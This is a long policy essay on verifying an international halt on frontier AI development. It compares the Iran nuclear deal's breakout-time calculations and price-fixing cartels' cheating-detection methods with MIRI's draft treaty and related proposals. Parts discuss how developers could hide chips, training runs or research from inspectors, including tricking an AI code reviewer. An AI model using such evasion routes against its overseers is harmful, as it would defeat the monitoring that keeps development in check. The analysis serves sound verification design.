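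The final text in July had a list of limits instead, which made much of what would otherwise have been preparation a breach. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium. It could run a single IR-5 and up to ten IR-4s together, but had to wait eight and a half years before testing the IR-6 and IR-8 in groups of up to 30. Welded pipes had to remix the enriched and depleted gas from these groups, so that the tests produced knowledge but no enriched uranium. Iran could still model new types on computers, even at universities, but it needed approval from the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, before testing a prototype. After eight years it could start manufacturing IR-6 and IR-8 machines, at first without rotors, the parts that spin.

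### Calculating the year

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces the unit to the physicist Paul Dirac in 1941 and gives the formula:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

*F* is the mass of uranium fed in, *P* the mass of enriched product and *W* the mass of depleted waste. Each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. The function *V* gives a kilogram of uranium a value that is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separation therefore increases the total value, and the SWU figure measures that increase. With this choice of *V*, a centrifuge does about the same separative work per year at any concentration, so a single number can describe each model.

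Suppose Iran starts with natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste. To make 27.8 kilograms at 90 percent, it must feed in about 6,063 kilograms and discard 6,035. The values of *V* are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. The work is about 49 + 34,830 − 29,520, or roughly 5,360 SWU. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimates the work at about 5,000 SWU and the IR-1's output at 0.75 to 1 SWU per year. At 1 SWU per year each, 5,060 machines need 12.7 months to do 5,360 SWU.

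The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also gets 12 months, but it assumes slower centrifuges (0.79 SWU) and a smaller bomb, whose 16-kilogram core takes about 4,000 SWU to produce. Combining the smaller bomb with the faster centrifuges gives 9.5 months, and combining the larger bomb with the slower ones gives 16, so the one-year estimate is in the middle of a fairly wide range.

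The same formula shows what each limit was worth:

| Starting material | Centrifuges | Work needed (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,060 IR-1 | 5,360 | 12.7 months |
| Natural uranium plus the permitted 300 kg | 5,060 IR-1 | 4,420 | 10.5 months |
| 1.1 tonnes of uranium at 3.67 percent | 5,060 IR-1 | 1,100 | 2.6 months |
| 50 kg of uranium at 60 percent | 5,060 IR-1 | 62 | 4–5 days |
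| Natural uranium | 5,060 IR-2m, at 4 SWU each | 5,360 | 3.2 months |

These times assume that Iran can rearrange its cascades instantly and adds no machines. In the third row, Iran leaves 1.5 percent uranium-235 in the waste, and in the fourth it leaves 20 percent, which wastes material but saves time.

The stock of enriched uranium matters so much because most of the enrichment effort comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.67 percent uranium-235 leaves about 26 of those 140, and enrichment to 60 percent leaves fewer than one. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, far more than the third row requires.

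For the last row, the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* estimates that the IR-2m, a newer model, does 3 to 5 SWU per year. Iran had installed 1,008 of these by 2015, according to the Wisconsin Project, but was not feeding them uranium. At 4 SWU each, they could have nearly doubled the capacity the deal allowed.

Defense One notes that negotiators could also trade one limit against another. On the figures above, Iran could have kept a second 300 kilograms and given up about 1,100 IR-1s without changing its breakout time.

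### What the measure leaves out

A country that has enriched uranium to weapons grade must still turn the gas into metal, shape it, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and make the device small enough for a missile. The IAEA estimates that converting pure highly enriched compounds into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, but only if the country has already built the factories and practised the process.

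When the negotiations ended, US intelligence thought Iran needed about a year for the steps in building a bomb other than making the uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran could do those steps while it made the uranium, so the total was still about a year. That figure is for a device suitable for a test explosion, and a weapon that a missile could deliver could take longer. Annex I also forbade some of the design work, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions, but a simulation is much harder to find than a hall full of centrifuges.

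The one-year estimate was also based on Iran using its declared sites. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a route known as sneakout. Defense One says this route would take much longer if Iran used only secret sites. The deal made secret sites hard to supply, because inspectors were to monitor uranium from the ore-processing stage for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes for 20.

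Inspectors could ask to visit a suspected secret site, but Iran had up to 24 days to resolve their concerns. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach an arrangement, the Joint Commission then had seven to decide, by five of its eight votes if necessary, and Iran had three more to comply. In testimony to the US Senate, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) argued that this was long enough to clear out a plant with tens or at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges, though not one with thousands. Iran had tried something similar in 2003 at a workshop called Kalaye Electric. It had several months to clean the site, but inspectors still found enriched uranium in a ventilation duct.

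A plant of the size Albright describes is dangerous mainly if it starts with enriched material. Its 300 machines, at 4 SWU each, would need about four and a half years to produce a significant quantity from natural uranium, but less than three weeks from uranium enriched to 60 percent. The limits on Iran's declared stock therefore also gave some protection against sneakout.

### Critics of the one-year figure

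Critics attacked the figure before the deal was complete. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that the Obama administration was not demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a stock of undeclared centrifuges. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would break out with only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges when it would have about 14,000 more in storage. He added that Iran could quickly turn solid uranium compounds back into gas and might need less than 25 kilograms for a bomb.

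Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied to Kuperman. Its author had helped write the American fact sheet on the 2013 interim deal. The paper accepts that Iran would use the stored centrifuges but says that installing and balancing them takes time. Iran had installed just over 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next, so installing 14,000 at that pace would take more than two years, and inspectors would notice. Destroying the spares, as Kuperman wanted, would have given Iran a reason to keep making replacements, and a legal production line could hide an illegal one. The planned limit also covered the solid compounds. The paper concedes that a smaller bomb is possible, but calls it doubtful that a country would risk so much on a first weapon and then skimp on the material.

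The reply about the installation rate was convincing for Iran in 2015, but less so later. *Coming Up Short*, from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, uses Iran's 2025 rate of about six cascades, or roughly 1,000 machines, a month. Its estimate for the original deal assumes two cascades a month and is nine months, or closer to a year including the time needed to rearrange the cascades.

Albright's main objection was that the one-year breakout time would not last. Iran planned to deploy advanced centrifuges in large numbers after year 13 of the deal, and once the limit on enrichment levels expired after year 15, breakout time could shrink to days without Iran breaking any rule. Institute for Science and International Security (2016) found that Iran's long-term plan appeared to put no restriction on building and deploying IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges after year 13.

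### Small excesses

Iran was always likely to come close to the 300-kilogram limit. Albright expected 5,000 centrifuges to produce about 100 kilograms a month, so Iran would have to dilute or export some of it almost every month. The Bipartisan Policy Center predicted that Iran would exceed the limit while it accumulated enough for a commercial shipment. On the figures above, each extra kilogram of gas shortened breakout time by about five and a half hours, so an excess of 10 kilograms shortened it by just over two days.

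Albright still wanted any excess to count as a violation, because Iran could avoid an excess at any time by pausing production or diluting what it had. The response could be proportionate, such as reporting the violation to the Joint Commission, delaying nuclear cooperation or restoring some sanctions. Restoring all sanctions would be the last resort.

In 2016 a dispute arose over heavy water, which certain reactors need and which can help a country make plutonium, the other bomb material. Annex I required Iran to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs, which were "estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" until Iran had rebuilt its reactor at Arak. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes in November. The United States treated 130 tonnes as a limit, while Iran argued that it was only an estimate. Both times Iran shipped the surplus abroad, and the deal continued.

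The excess heavy water brought Iran no closer to a bomb. The deal had required Iran to fill the core vessel of the old Arak reactor with concrete, so it had nowhere to use the extra water. But ignoring the excess would have shown Iran that the other parties were not enforcing the limit. Pressing Iran to export the surplus, without punishing it, was a sensible response. Better drafting would have avoided the argument about the word "estimated". Chin and Lincy (2017) concluded in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* that Iran was largely keeping to the main restrictions but was "pressing against" them.

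### Iran's departures after 2019

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and then restored US sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then abandoned them in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on the enrichment level. It then abandoned the limits on research, the ban on enrichment at Fordow and the cap on the number of centrifuges. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

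Iran called these steps remedial and said it would reverse them once it received the promised sanctions relief. It relied on a clause in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* that lets a party stop meeting some or all of its commitments if the others do not keep theirs. The United States and the European parties called the same steps violations, and in January 2020 Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure. The two sides disagreed about whether the American withdrawal justified Iran's conduct, but nobody seriously disputed the quantities, because the IAEA was measuring them.

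The steps were also less reversible than Iran suggested. Iran could dilute its enriched uranium or ship it out, but it would still know how to run better centrifuges. By March 2022 its breakout time was down to about a week, according to a State Department official cited by the Congressional Research Service. Other officials said that even a full return to the limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time, because of what Iran had learned. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* had warned that this might happen. The strategicsimplicity model now gives a breakout time of four to five months under the old limits, and only six to seven months if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium. The research rules had looked secondary in 2015 because no single experiment brought Iran much closer to a bomb, but breaking them had the most lasting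 effect.

The measure also became less useful as the number fell. In April 2022 a State Department official estimated that the remaining work on a weapon would still take about a year, so "one week" covered only a small part of the time needed to build one. Most of that time would now go to weapon work, which inspectors could barely see, rather than to enrichment.

### The loss of inspections

Iran stopped the deal's additional monitoring in February 2021 but kept admitting inspectors under its older agreement with the IAEA. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and the inspectors left. UN sanctions returned that September under the deal's "snapback" procedure, as Iran International reported. Iran had agreed in Cairo to restart inspections, but it declared that agreement void without having taken any steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's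 *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). But in September, Iran said routine inspections were "materially impracticable" while it was under attack (state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026)). At a UN Security Council meeting in October, Grossi was still urging Iran to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

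The IAEA believes that Iran still has its enriched uranium, including about 440 kilograms at up to 60 percent. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material was under rubble and that there was no plan to recover it. Officials on both sides say that Iran has not resumed enrichment. But without inspectors, outsiders do not know how many centrifuges Iran has left or whether it has moved any of the uranium.

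### What made the measure workable

Breakout time worked as a measure because a uranium bomb has one physical bottleneck, which is enriching the uranium. Enrichment required either many centrifuges or a long time. Iran could reduce those requirements by designing better centrifuges, but it then had to build and test them, and the annex named the models it could test.

The parties also settled the conversion rates in advance. The stock limit covered uranium "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", so Iran could not get around it by converting gas to powder. Before the deal took effect, the parties had to agree on how to describe each type of centrifuge and how to measure the performance of three of those types. The rates did not have to be exactly right. Even if 25 kilograms is too high for a first bomb, a fixed figure let everyone see whether a change brought Iran closer to a bomb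 and by roughly how much. Calculating a breakout time for AI would require similar rates between chips, algorithms and capability.

Finally, inspectors could supply the numbers. They had the right to visit Natanz daily, Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 of them, and instruments and electronic seals recorded what happened between visits. The formula for separative work still holds, but since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has had reliable figures to put into it.

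## Price-fixing cartels: how members defined and detected cheating

A price-fixing cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to charge more, or sell less, than they would in open competition. As in a halt, members do best as a group if everyone complies, but each would do better by cheating while the others comply. Most countries outlaw these agreements, so one member cannot sue another for cheating. Cartels also have no equivalent of the inspectors who measured Iran's uranium. Members mostly judge each other by sales figures and rumours, and court cases have left detailed records of how they do this.

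### Secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated policing a cartel as a problem of information. Suppose the members agree on a price of $100 and one of them quietly offers a large customer $95. The cheating member wins the order and still earns most of the cartel profit on it. Once the others find out, they match the offer and the advantage disappears, so Stigler saw enforcement as basically a matter of detection. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where undercutting earns little, or limit itself to the parts of the market it can watch.

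Rivals are more likely to notice a cartel member's cheating if it offers price cuts to many customers. If they have a probability *p* of hearing about any one offer, the probability that they hear about at least one of *n* offers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01, this is 63 percent for 100 customers and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. A member that wants to avoid detection therefore makes a few large deals instead of many small ones.

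Even if rivals hear that a member has offered a discount, they may not be able to trust the report. Customers invent offers to get a real discount, and an accused member will deny the offer or blame a disobedient employee. In Stigler's model, cartel members therefore watch for customers who change suppliers. Customers also switch for reasons unrelated to cheating, so the members have to decide how many lost customers amount to proof.

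*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating in a cartel to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. With a fair die, the chance of losing at least that many is about 8 percent. The chance of losing at least 40 rounds out of 100 is 2 percent, and losing at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never happens. The player loses 40 percent of the rounds in all three cases, but can safely accuse someone of cheating only after the longest game.

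Members can also get more evidence by pooling their records. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers share 100 regular customers, 90 percent of whom normally stay with their supplier. A cheat can raise its sales by about 50 percent by taking a few customers from each rival, because no single rival loses enough to become suspicious. If the nine rivals combine their figures, the cheat can gain only about 29 percent before they notice. Pooling has limits, though, because the cheat may be one of the members supplying records.

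Stigler thought the best way to deter secret price cuts was to fix each member's market share, inspect output, and redistribute the gains of anyone who sold more than their share, so that a secret cut would earn nothing. But this leaves evidence in the output records that antitrust authorities can find.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can discipline its members when they see only the market price. That price falls if a member secretly produces too much, but it also falls when demand is weak, and nobody can observe demand directly. In the model, members agree on a trigger price in advance. If the market price drops below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time, which costs them all money, before restricting output again.

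A member considering overproducing weighs the extra profit against the greater risk of a price war. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, overproducing does not pay, so nobody does it. Price wars still break out because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. The members know that nobody cheated, but they go through with the price war anyway because cheating would become profitable again if low prices had no consequences.

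Green and Porter illustrate this with figures close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s. In any normal week, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. On average, 40 normal weeks pass between price wars, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time punishing cheating that did not happen.

An example shows what the members gain and lose by moving the trigger. Suppose the price varies with demand and is normally distributed, with an average of $100 in an honest month and a standard deviation of $10. One cheat lowers the average to $85, and a month of cheating earns $1 million.

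| Trigger price | Chance of a false alarm in an honest month | Chance of catching a cheat in a given month | Average time to catch a persistent cheat | Smallest penalty that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 15.9% | 69% | 1.4 months | $1.9 million |
| $85 | 6.7% | 50% | 2 months | $2.3 million |
| $80 | 2.3% | 31% | 3.2 months | $3.5 million |
| $75 | 0.6% | 16% | 6.3 months | $6.6 million |

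The last column is the gain from cheating divided by how much cheating raises the chance of a price war. At $80, for example, cheating raises that chance from 2.3 to 30.9 percent, so to deter cheating, a price war must cost the cheater at least $1 million / 0.286, or $3.5 million.

With the trigger at $90, false alarms start about two price wars a year. At $75 they start one about every 13 years, but persistent cheating lasts six months on average before it triggers a price war, and the penalty has to be more than three times as large. Even so, false alarms cost each honest member about $40,000 a month at $75, compared with $300,000 at $90. A cartel whose members can survive a severe price war should therefore punish rarely and harshly. If its members could survive only a $3 million loss, it would need a trigger of around $85 and would have a false alarm roughly every 15 months.

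More evidence reduces both errors but takes time to collect. If the cartel waits four months and averages the prices from that period, the standard deviation halves to $5. With a trigger of $92.50, it then catches 93 percent of those who cheat throughout the period, and the chance of a false alarm is 6.7 percent per four months.

### The Sugar Institute

In Green and Porter's model, firms cannot single out a suspect, and they respond to a low price without discussing it. Members of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners founded in the late 1920s, discussed suspected cheating at length. According to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the institute had a Code of Ethics with rules of trade that made price cuts easier to see, but it never fixed prices or set production quotas or market shares.

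Refined sugar varies little between refiners, so list prices were easy to compare. But a refiner could undercut its rivals without changing its list price, for example by storing a customer's sugar for free or paying part of the freight. The Institute therefore standardised the terms of sale. Members announced their prices and terms openly and were supposed to offer every customer the same ones. Any special deal then broke the rules, so rivals no longer had to work out what it was worth.

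Some rules covered arrangements that were not themselves price cuts. A broker who also ran a warehouse could collect a generous storage fee from the refiner and pass part of it to the buyer, so the Institute wanted such businesses to choose one trade or the other. In the terms used for a halt, this made a convenient way of circumventing the agreement a breach in itself.

Genesove and Mullin's 2001 article, *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, draws on detailed notes of the refiners' weekly meetings. The standard terms did not cover every case, so members argued over what counted as a concession. They used the meetings to interpret and adapt the rules, to explain their own plans so that rivals would not mistake them for cheating, and to decide whether a member had cheated. Some members cheated, which never happens in Green and Porter's model. The others usually responded with much less than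 full retaliation.

This restraint made sense because a price war would have cost every refiner far more than one improper freight allowance. It also gave an accused member a chance to explain itself before anyone retaliated. The notes cannot show how much the refiners would have cheated if a price war had not been possible.

Federal courts ruled against the Institute in 1934 and 1936, although it had never set a price. AI companies that copied its methods without legal protection would also risk losing in court, and the AI companies' slowdown in autumn 2026 has already led to an antitrust suit.

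### Lysine: quotas, audits and compensation

Farmers add lysine, an amino acid, to pig and poultry feed. In the early 1990s the five main producers ran a worldwide cartel, for which the European Union fined them almost €110 million (European Commission, *Commission fines ADM, Ajinomoto, others in lysine cartel*, 2000). Most buyers were companies that negotiated prices privately, so members could not easily check what the others charged.

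The lysine cartel checked how much each member sold against a quota. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) gives the quotas for 1992: 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto of Japan, 48,000 for the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), and 63,500 for the other three members together. The members also agreed on prices, but quotas made secret discounts less important. At a meeting in March 1994, an ADM executive said he would keep to the agreed prices if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons that year, and added, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". The following January, ADM reported sales of 68,334 tons, 2 percent above the target, which its representative called "almost on target". Both remarks come from video recordings of the meetings, quoted in *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007).

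Each company in the lysine cartel reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly "scorecards". A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs. As long as the price was above the cost of production, these purchases moved profit from companies over their quotas to companies under them.

According to the 2007 article, a cartel might need such transfers because one member's extra sale is another's lost sale in a market of fixed size. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either has more than 70 percent of the market. A firm that cuts its price slightly becomes more likely to pass 70 percent, but its rival becomes less likely to by the same amount. The overall risk of a price war stays the same, so the threat doesn't deter cheating. To deter it, the cartel has to treat the apparent overseller differently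 from the apparent victim.

In their 2011 model, compensation makes it less profitable to take sales from other members. Suppose each of five members pays $40 for every ton it sells, split equally among the other four. A member that takes a one-ton sale from a rival pays $40 and loses the $10 it would have received from that rival, so the sale costs it an extra $50. A larger payment supports a higher cartel price.

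It also gives members a stronger reason to hide sales, since each hidden ton saves $40. In the model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, so a company that hides sales puts itself at risk along with the other members. This works only if demand is fairly steady, because otherwise honest reports in a weak month would bring down the cartel too often. In the simplest version with five members, average sales must be above 80 percent of the highest possible level.

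The actual members did hide some sales. Cheil of South Korea admitted giving the others "misleading" figures. Ajinomoto, whose own executive compiled the scorecards, concealed 3,500 tons, about 5 percent of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. An internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand ..." Harrington and Skrzypacz still consider the agreement largely successful. They also note that hidden sales are hard to find because a company can prove with an invoice that it made a sale, but no document proves that it did not make one.

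Other cartels used similar methods. Citric acid producers set market shares based on their average sales over the previous three years and had independent Swiss auditors check members' reports. In November 1991 they decided that one member, Haarmann and Reimer, had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it apparently did. The written terms of the International Steel Agreement of 1926 required a country to pay $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and entitled it to $2 for each ton below. The agreement had no provision for a country that refused to pay.

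### Spare capacity in the lysine cartel

The lysine cartel's quotas limited how much members sold, not how much they could produce. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000*, Cheil entered the market in 1991 with a capacity of around 10,000 tons and began expanding to 40,000 at the end of 1993, while Sewon began expanding from 30,000 to 50,000 tons in 1994. Both were preparing to sell far more than their 1992 quotas of 6,000 and 20,500 tons, but the Commission's case concerned agreements on prices, sales volumes and the exchange of sales figures, not on building plants. The cartel apparently did not restrict inputs, though agreements between competitors can do so, as when employers promise not to hire each other's staff.

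The producers monitored capacity. At a meeting in Tokyo in March 1991, before ADM had started selling, Kyowa told the other Asian producers that ADM's 24 fermentation tanks would be running normally by mid-April. It also reported that ADM planned to make 27,000 tons in its first year, 45,000 in the second and 60,000 in the third. The Asian producers had already agreed in February to keep their 1991 exports at or below 1990 levels, and Sewon had promised to limit its sales until ADM reached full production.

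A cartel can leave its members' production capacity unrestricted because unused capacity takes no customers from other members. If a member starts using it to cheat, the others lose orders and can respond within weeks or months. A developer's idle chips are also harmless until it trains a model on them, but its rivals would not lose customers during the training run and might learn of it only when the model was finished.

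### What a halt could copy

The Sugar Institute's standard terms suggest that a halt agreement should describe what developers may do, as well as what they may not. For example, developers could register all permitted training jobs in a few standard formats and divide their compute into the same categories. An unregistered job would then be a violation even if its purpose was unclear, and inspectors would not first have to estimate its effect on capabilities. However, honest developers could no longer organise their work as they like.

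This approach suits compute better than research. Stigler observed that collusion becomes less feasible as its basis becomes less clear, and he gave "directions of research" as his example of a vague set of alternatives. AI laboratories can agree on what a FLOP is, just as lysine producers could agree on what a ton of lysine was, but they would find it much harder to agree on a unit of algorithmic progress.

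Shared records would also help, particularly if someone outside the group knew the total. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that if cartel members know the size of the market, they can detect a false sales report because the reports don't add up to the total. Chip makers' delivery records could serve the same purpose for AI developers. If developers declared fewer chips than the makers had delivered to them, at least one developer would be hiding some, though the total would not reveal which. Records of declared chips would still not prove that a developer had no others.

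Small penalties for small violations would let the parties enforce minor rules without threatening to end the halt. For example, a developer that used 2 percent more compute than its allowance could be required to leave twice the excess idle in the next quarter, much as the steel agreement charged $4 a ton for excess production. The response to Iran's surplus heavy water was similarly mild, but it was not set in advance.

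Compensation works less well when a violation produces a better model. A lysine producer that sold too much can hand over the extra profit, but a developer keeps what it learned from a forbidden run. It might have to delete the model and share its findings, but sharing would spread the capability the halt was meant to prevent.

### Why cartels can tolerate more cheating

A cartel that fails to detect a month of cheating loses some of that month's profits and can carry on as before. *A Critique of Cartel Theory* (Ulen, 1979) quotes John Murray Forbes, a nineteenth-century American railway president, as saying "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition." Green and Porter's model depends on the same resilience. It assumes the industry is stable over time, so a member who cheats today faces the same rivals, with the same power to punish it, after the price war.

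In AI, a few months of cheating might produce a model that speeds up the cheater's research. The cheater's lead could then grow, and by the time its rivals found out, they might no longer be able to punish it. Nobody knows whether such a lead would be permanent, but a party that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to fear later penalties.

In the earlier example, if cheating earned $100 million instead of $1 million, the smallest sufficient penalty at the $90 trigger would rise from $1.9 million to about $188 million. Even with perfect detection, the penalty would have to be $100 million, and the parties would have to be able to impose it. For a large training run, they would do better to intervene before it pays off.

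That leaves less time to collect evidence than a cartel has. In Gan's scenario of a two-year pause, it leaves under six months. Averaging four months of data, as the imaginary cartel did to get better evidence, would use up most of that time. Monthly scorecards may be enough to catch small excesses, but catching a large run in time would probably require continuous monitoring or earlier warning from the preparations for it.

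## Two draft rules for an AI halt and what each forbids

Two organisations have written rules for AI development detailed enough to apply to particular cases. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options the US government could impose on American companies. One would stop frontier development, and the others would mostly slow it.

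No government has adopted either proposal. MIRI's team calls the numbers in its draft best guesses. The AI Futures Project worked out its options in "the better part of a week", after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter supporting pacing AI development.

### Training runs and chip clusters

The MIRI draft allows training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, requires advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbids anything larger. The upper limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. MIRI's team chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms, and because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

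For a run that needs approval, the developer must provide its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on a whitelist maintained by the agreement's technical agency, which can also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, treated 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, but the November draft requires both written approvals before a run can start.

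These rules would stop a developer from training a model just below the cap, enlarging it and training it again. If the second stage counts as part of the original training, the total exceeds the cap of 10^24 FLOP. If it counts as post-training, a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies. The draft's definition of a run leaves unclear whether to add up smaller rounds of post-training on one model, such as ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each of which is under the limit. But each round would need the inspectors' approval, so the developer could hardly hide what it was doing.

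The draft also covers any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together on one job. With 16 H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and one of 10^24 takes two years, so the owner of a smaller cluster could not easily reach the forbidden range.

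Within 120 days, each country must move its covered clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction, which prevents owners from writing off chips and then using them in secret.

An undeclared cluster is therefore a breach even if nobody has trained anything on it. The draft also settles the question of intent by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. MIRI's team thinks intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Like the test ban's zero-yield standard, the limit is stricter than inspectors could reliably enforce from outside.

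### Models that already exist

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that exceeded the training limit in mid-2025. Developers had released many of these for anyone to download, so a ban on using them would have been unenforceable. The draft limits how far anyone can improve existing models by counting any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which is capped at 10^23 FLOP.

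This permission depends on the MIRI team's judgment in August 2025 that running existing models would not contribute much to creating superintelligence. The team acknowledged that models able to automate AI development would also require controls on inference. A year later, Scher, who co-wrote the draft, expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. A halt that began now would therefore need rules on which existing models may run and what work they may do, which the draft only outlines. It requires inspectors to check how declared chips are used, and owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify.

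### Controlled and prohibited research

MIRI's team cites an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would be monitoring home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

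Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- methods that significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the training limits
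- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Some of this research would be "controlled", meaning it could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and opened it to international review. The rest would be prohibited, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it, or help others do it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

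The draft leaves a division of the technical agency, with a representative from each member country, to decide which research is controlled and which is prohibited, and to revise those decisions as the field changes. The division would also have to interpret words like "dramatically". A method that cuts the cost of training by 5 percent is hardly dramatic, but 14 such methods together halve the cost. Countries that signed the draft would be accepting a procedure for defining defection before much of the definition had been written. That makes the rule adaptable, but researchers could rely on it only if the division answered questions quickly and published its answers.

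Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that explains the rules to researchers whose work is close to what the rules forbid, and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which it would pass on to the international division. A researcher who came across a better training method during permitted work could report it instead of hiding it or breaking the rules by using it. The article also suggests interviews with researchers, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

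### Ways to verify limits on research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions, without taking a position on which research to restrict. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, could make compliance more likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number | Examples | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, lie detectors | Lie detectors are unreliable, and the authorities may not know whom to interview |
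| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, signed statements from several employees | Developers might trick the AI reviewer, and a competent cheat could arrange false statements |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning what people ask models to do | Neither covers undeclared chips, and users can disguise requests |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting capable models and algorithmic secrets from theft | A secret can be a small piece of knowledge, and protecting it only delays a determined state |

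Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families.

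Declared organisations could register their research plans in advance. If prohibited research were later found at one of these organisations, either the authorities had misjudged the plan or the researchers had evaded registration. Evading registration would be a clear violation whatever the research was for, much as any special deal broke the Sugar Institute's rules. But researchers often cannot predict what a project will lead to.

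Inspectors checking training runs could catch people who develop a method in secret and then need a large, monitored cluster to apply it, because the method would not be on the whitelist. A country with a large secret data centre could avoid this check, and Scher regards such sites as the hardest problem. Secret sites become more dangerous as AI systems take over research, because a project would then need chips but few human experts, and human experts are the people most likely to inform on it.

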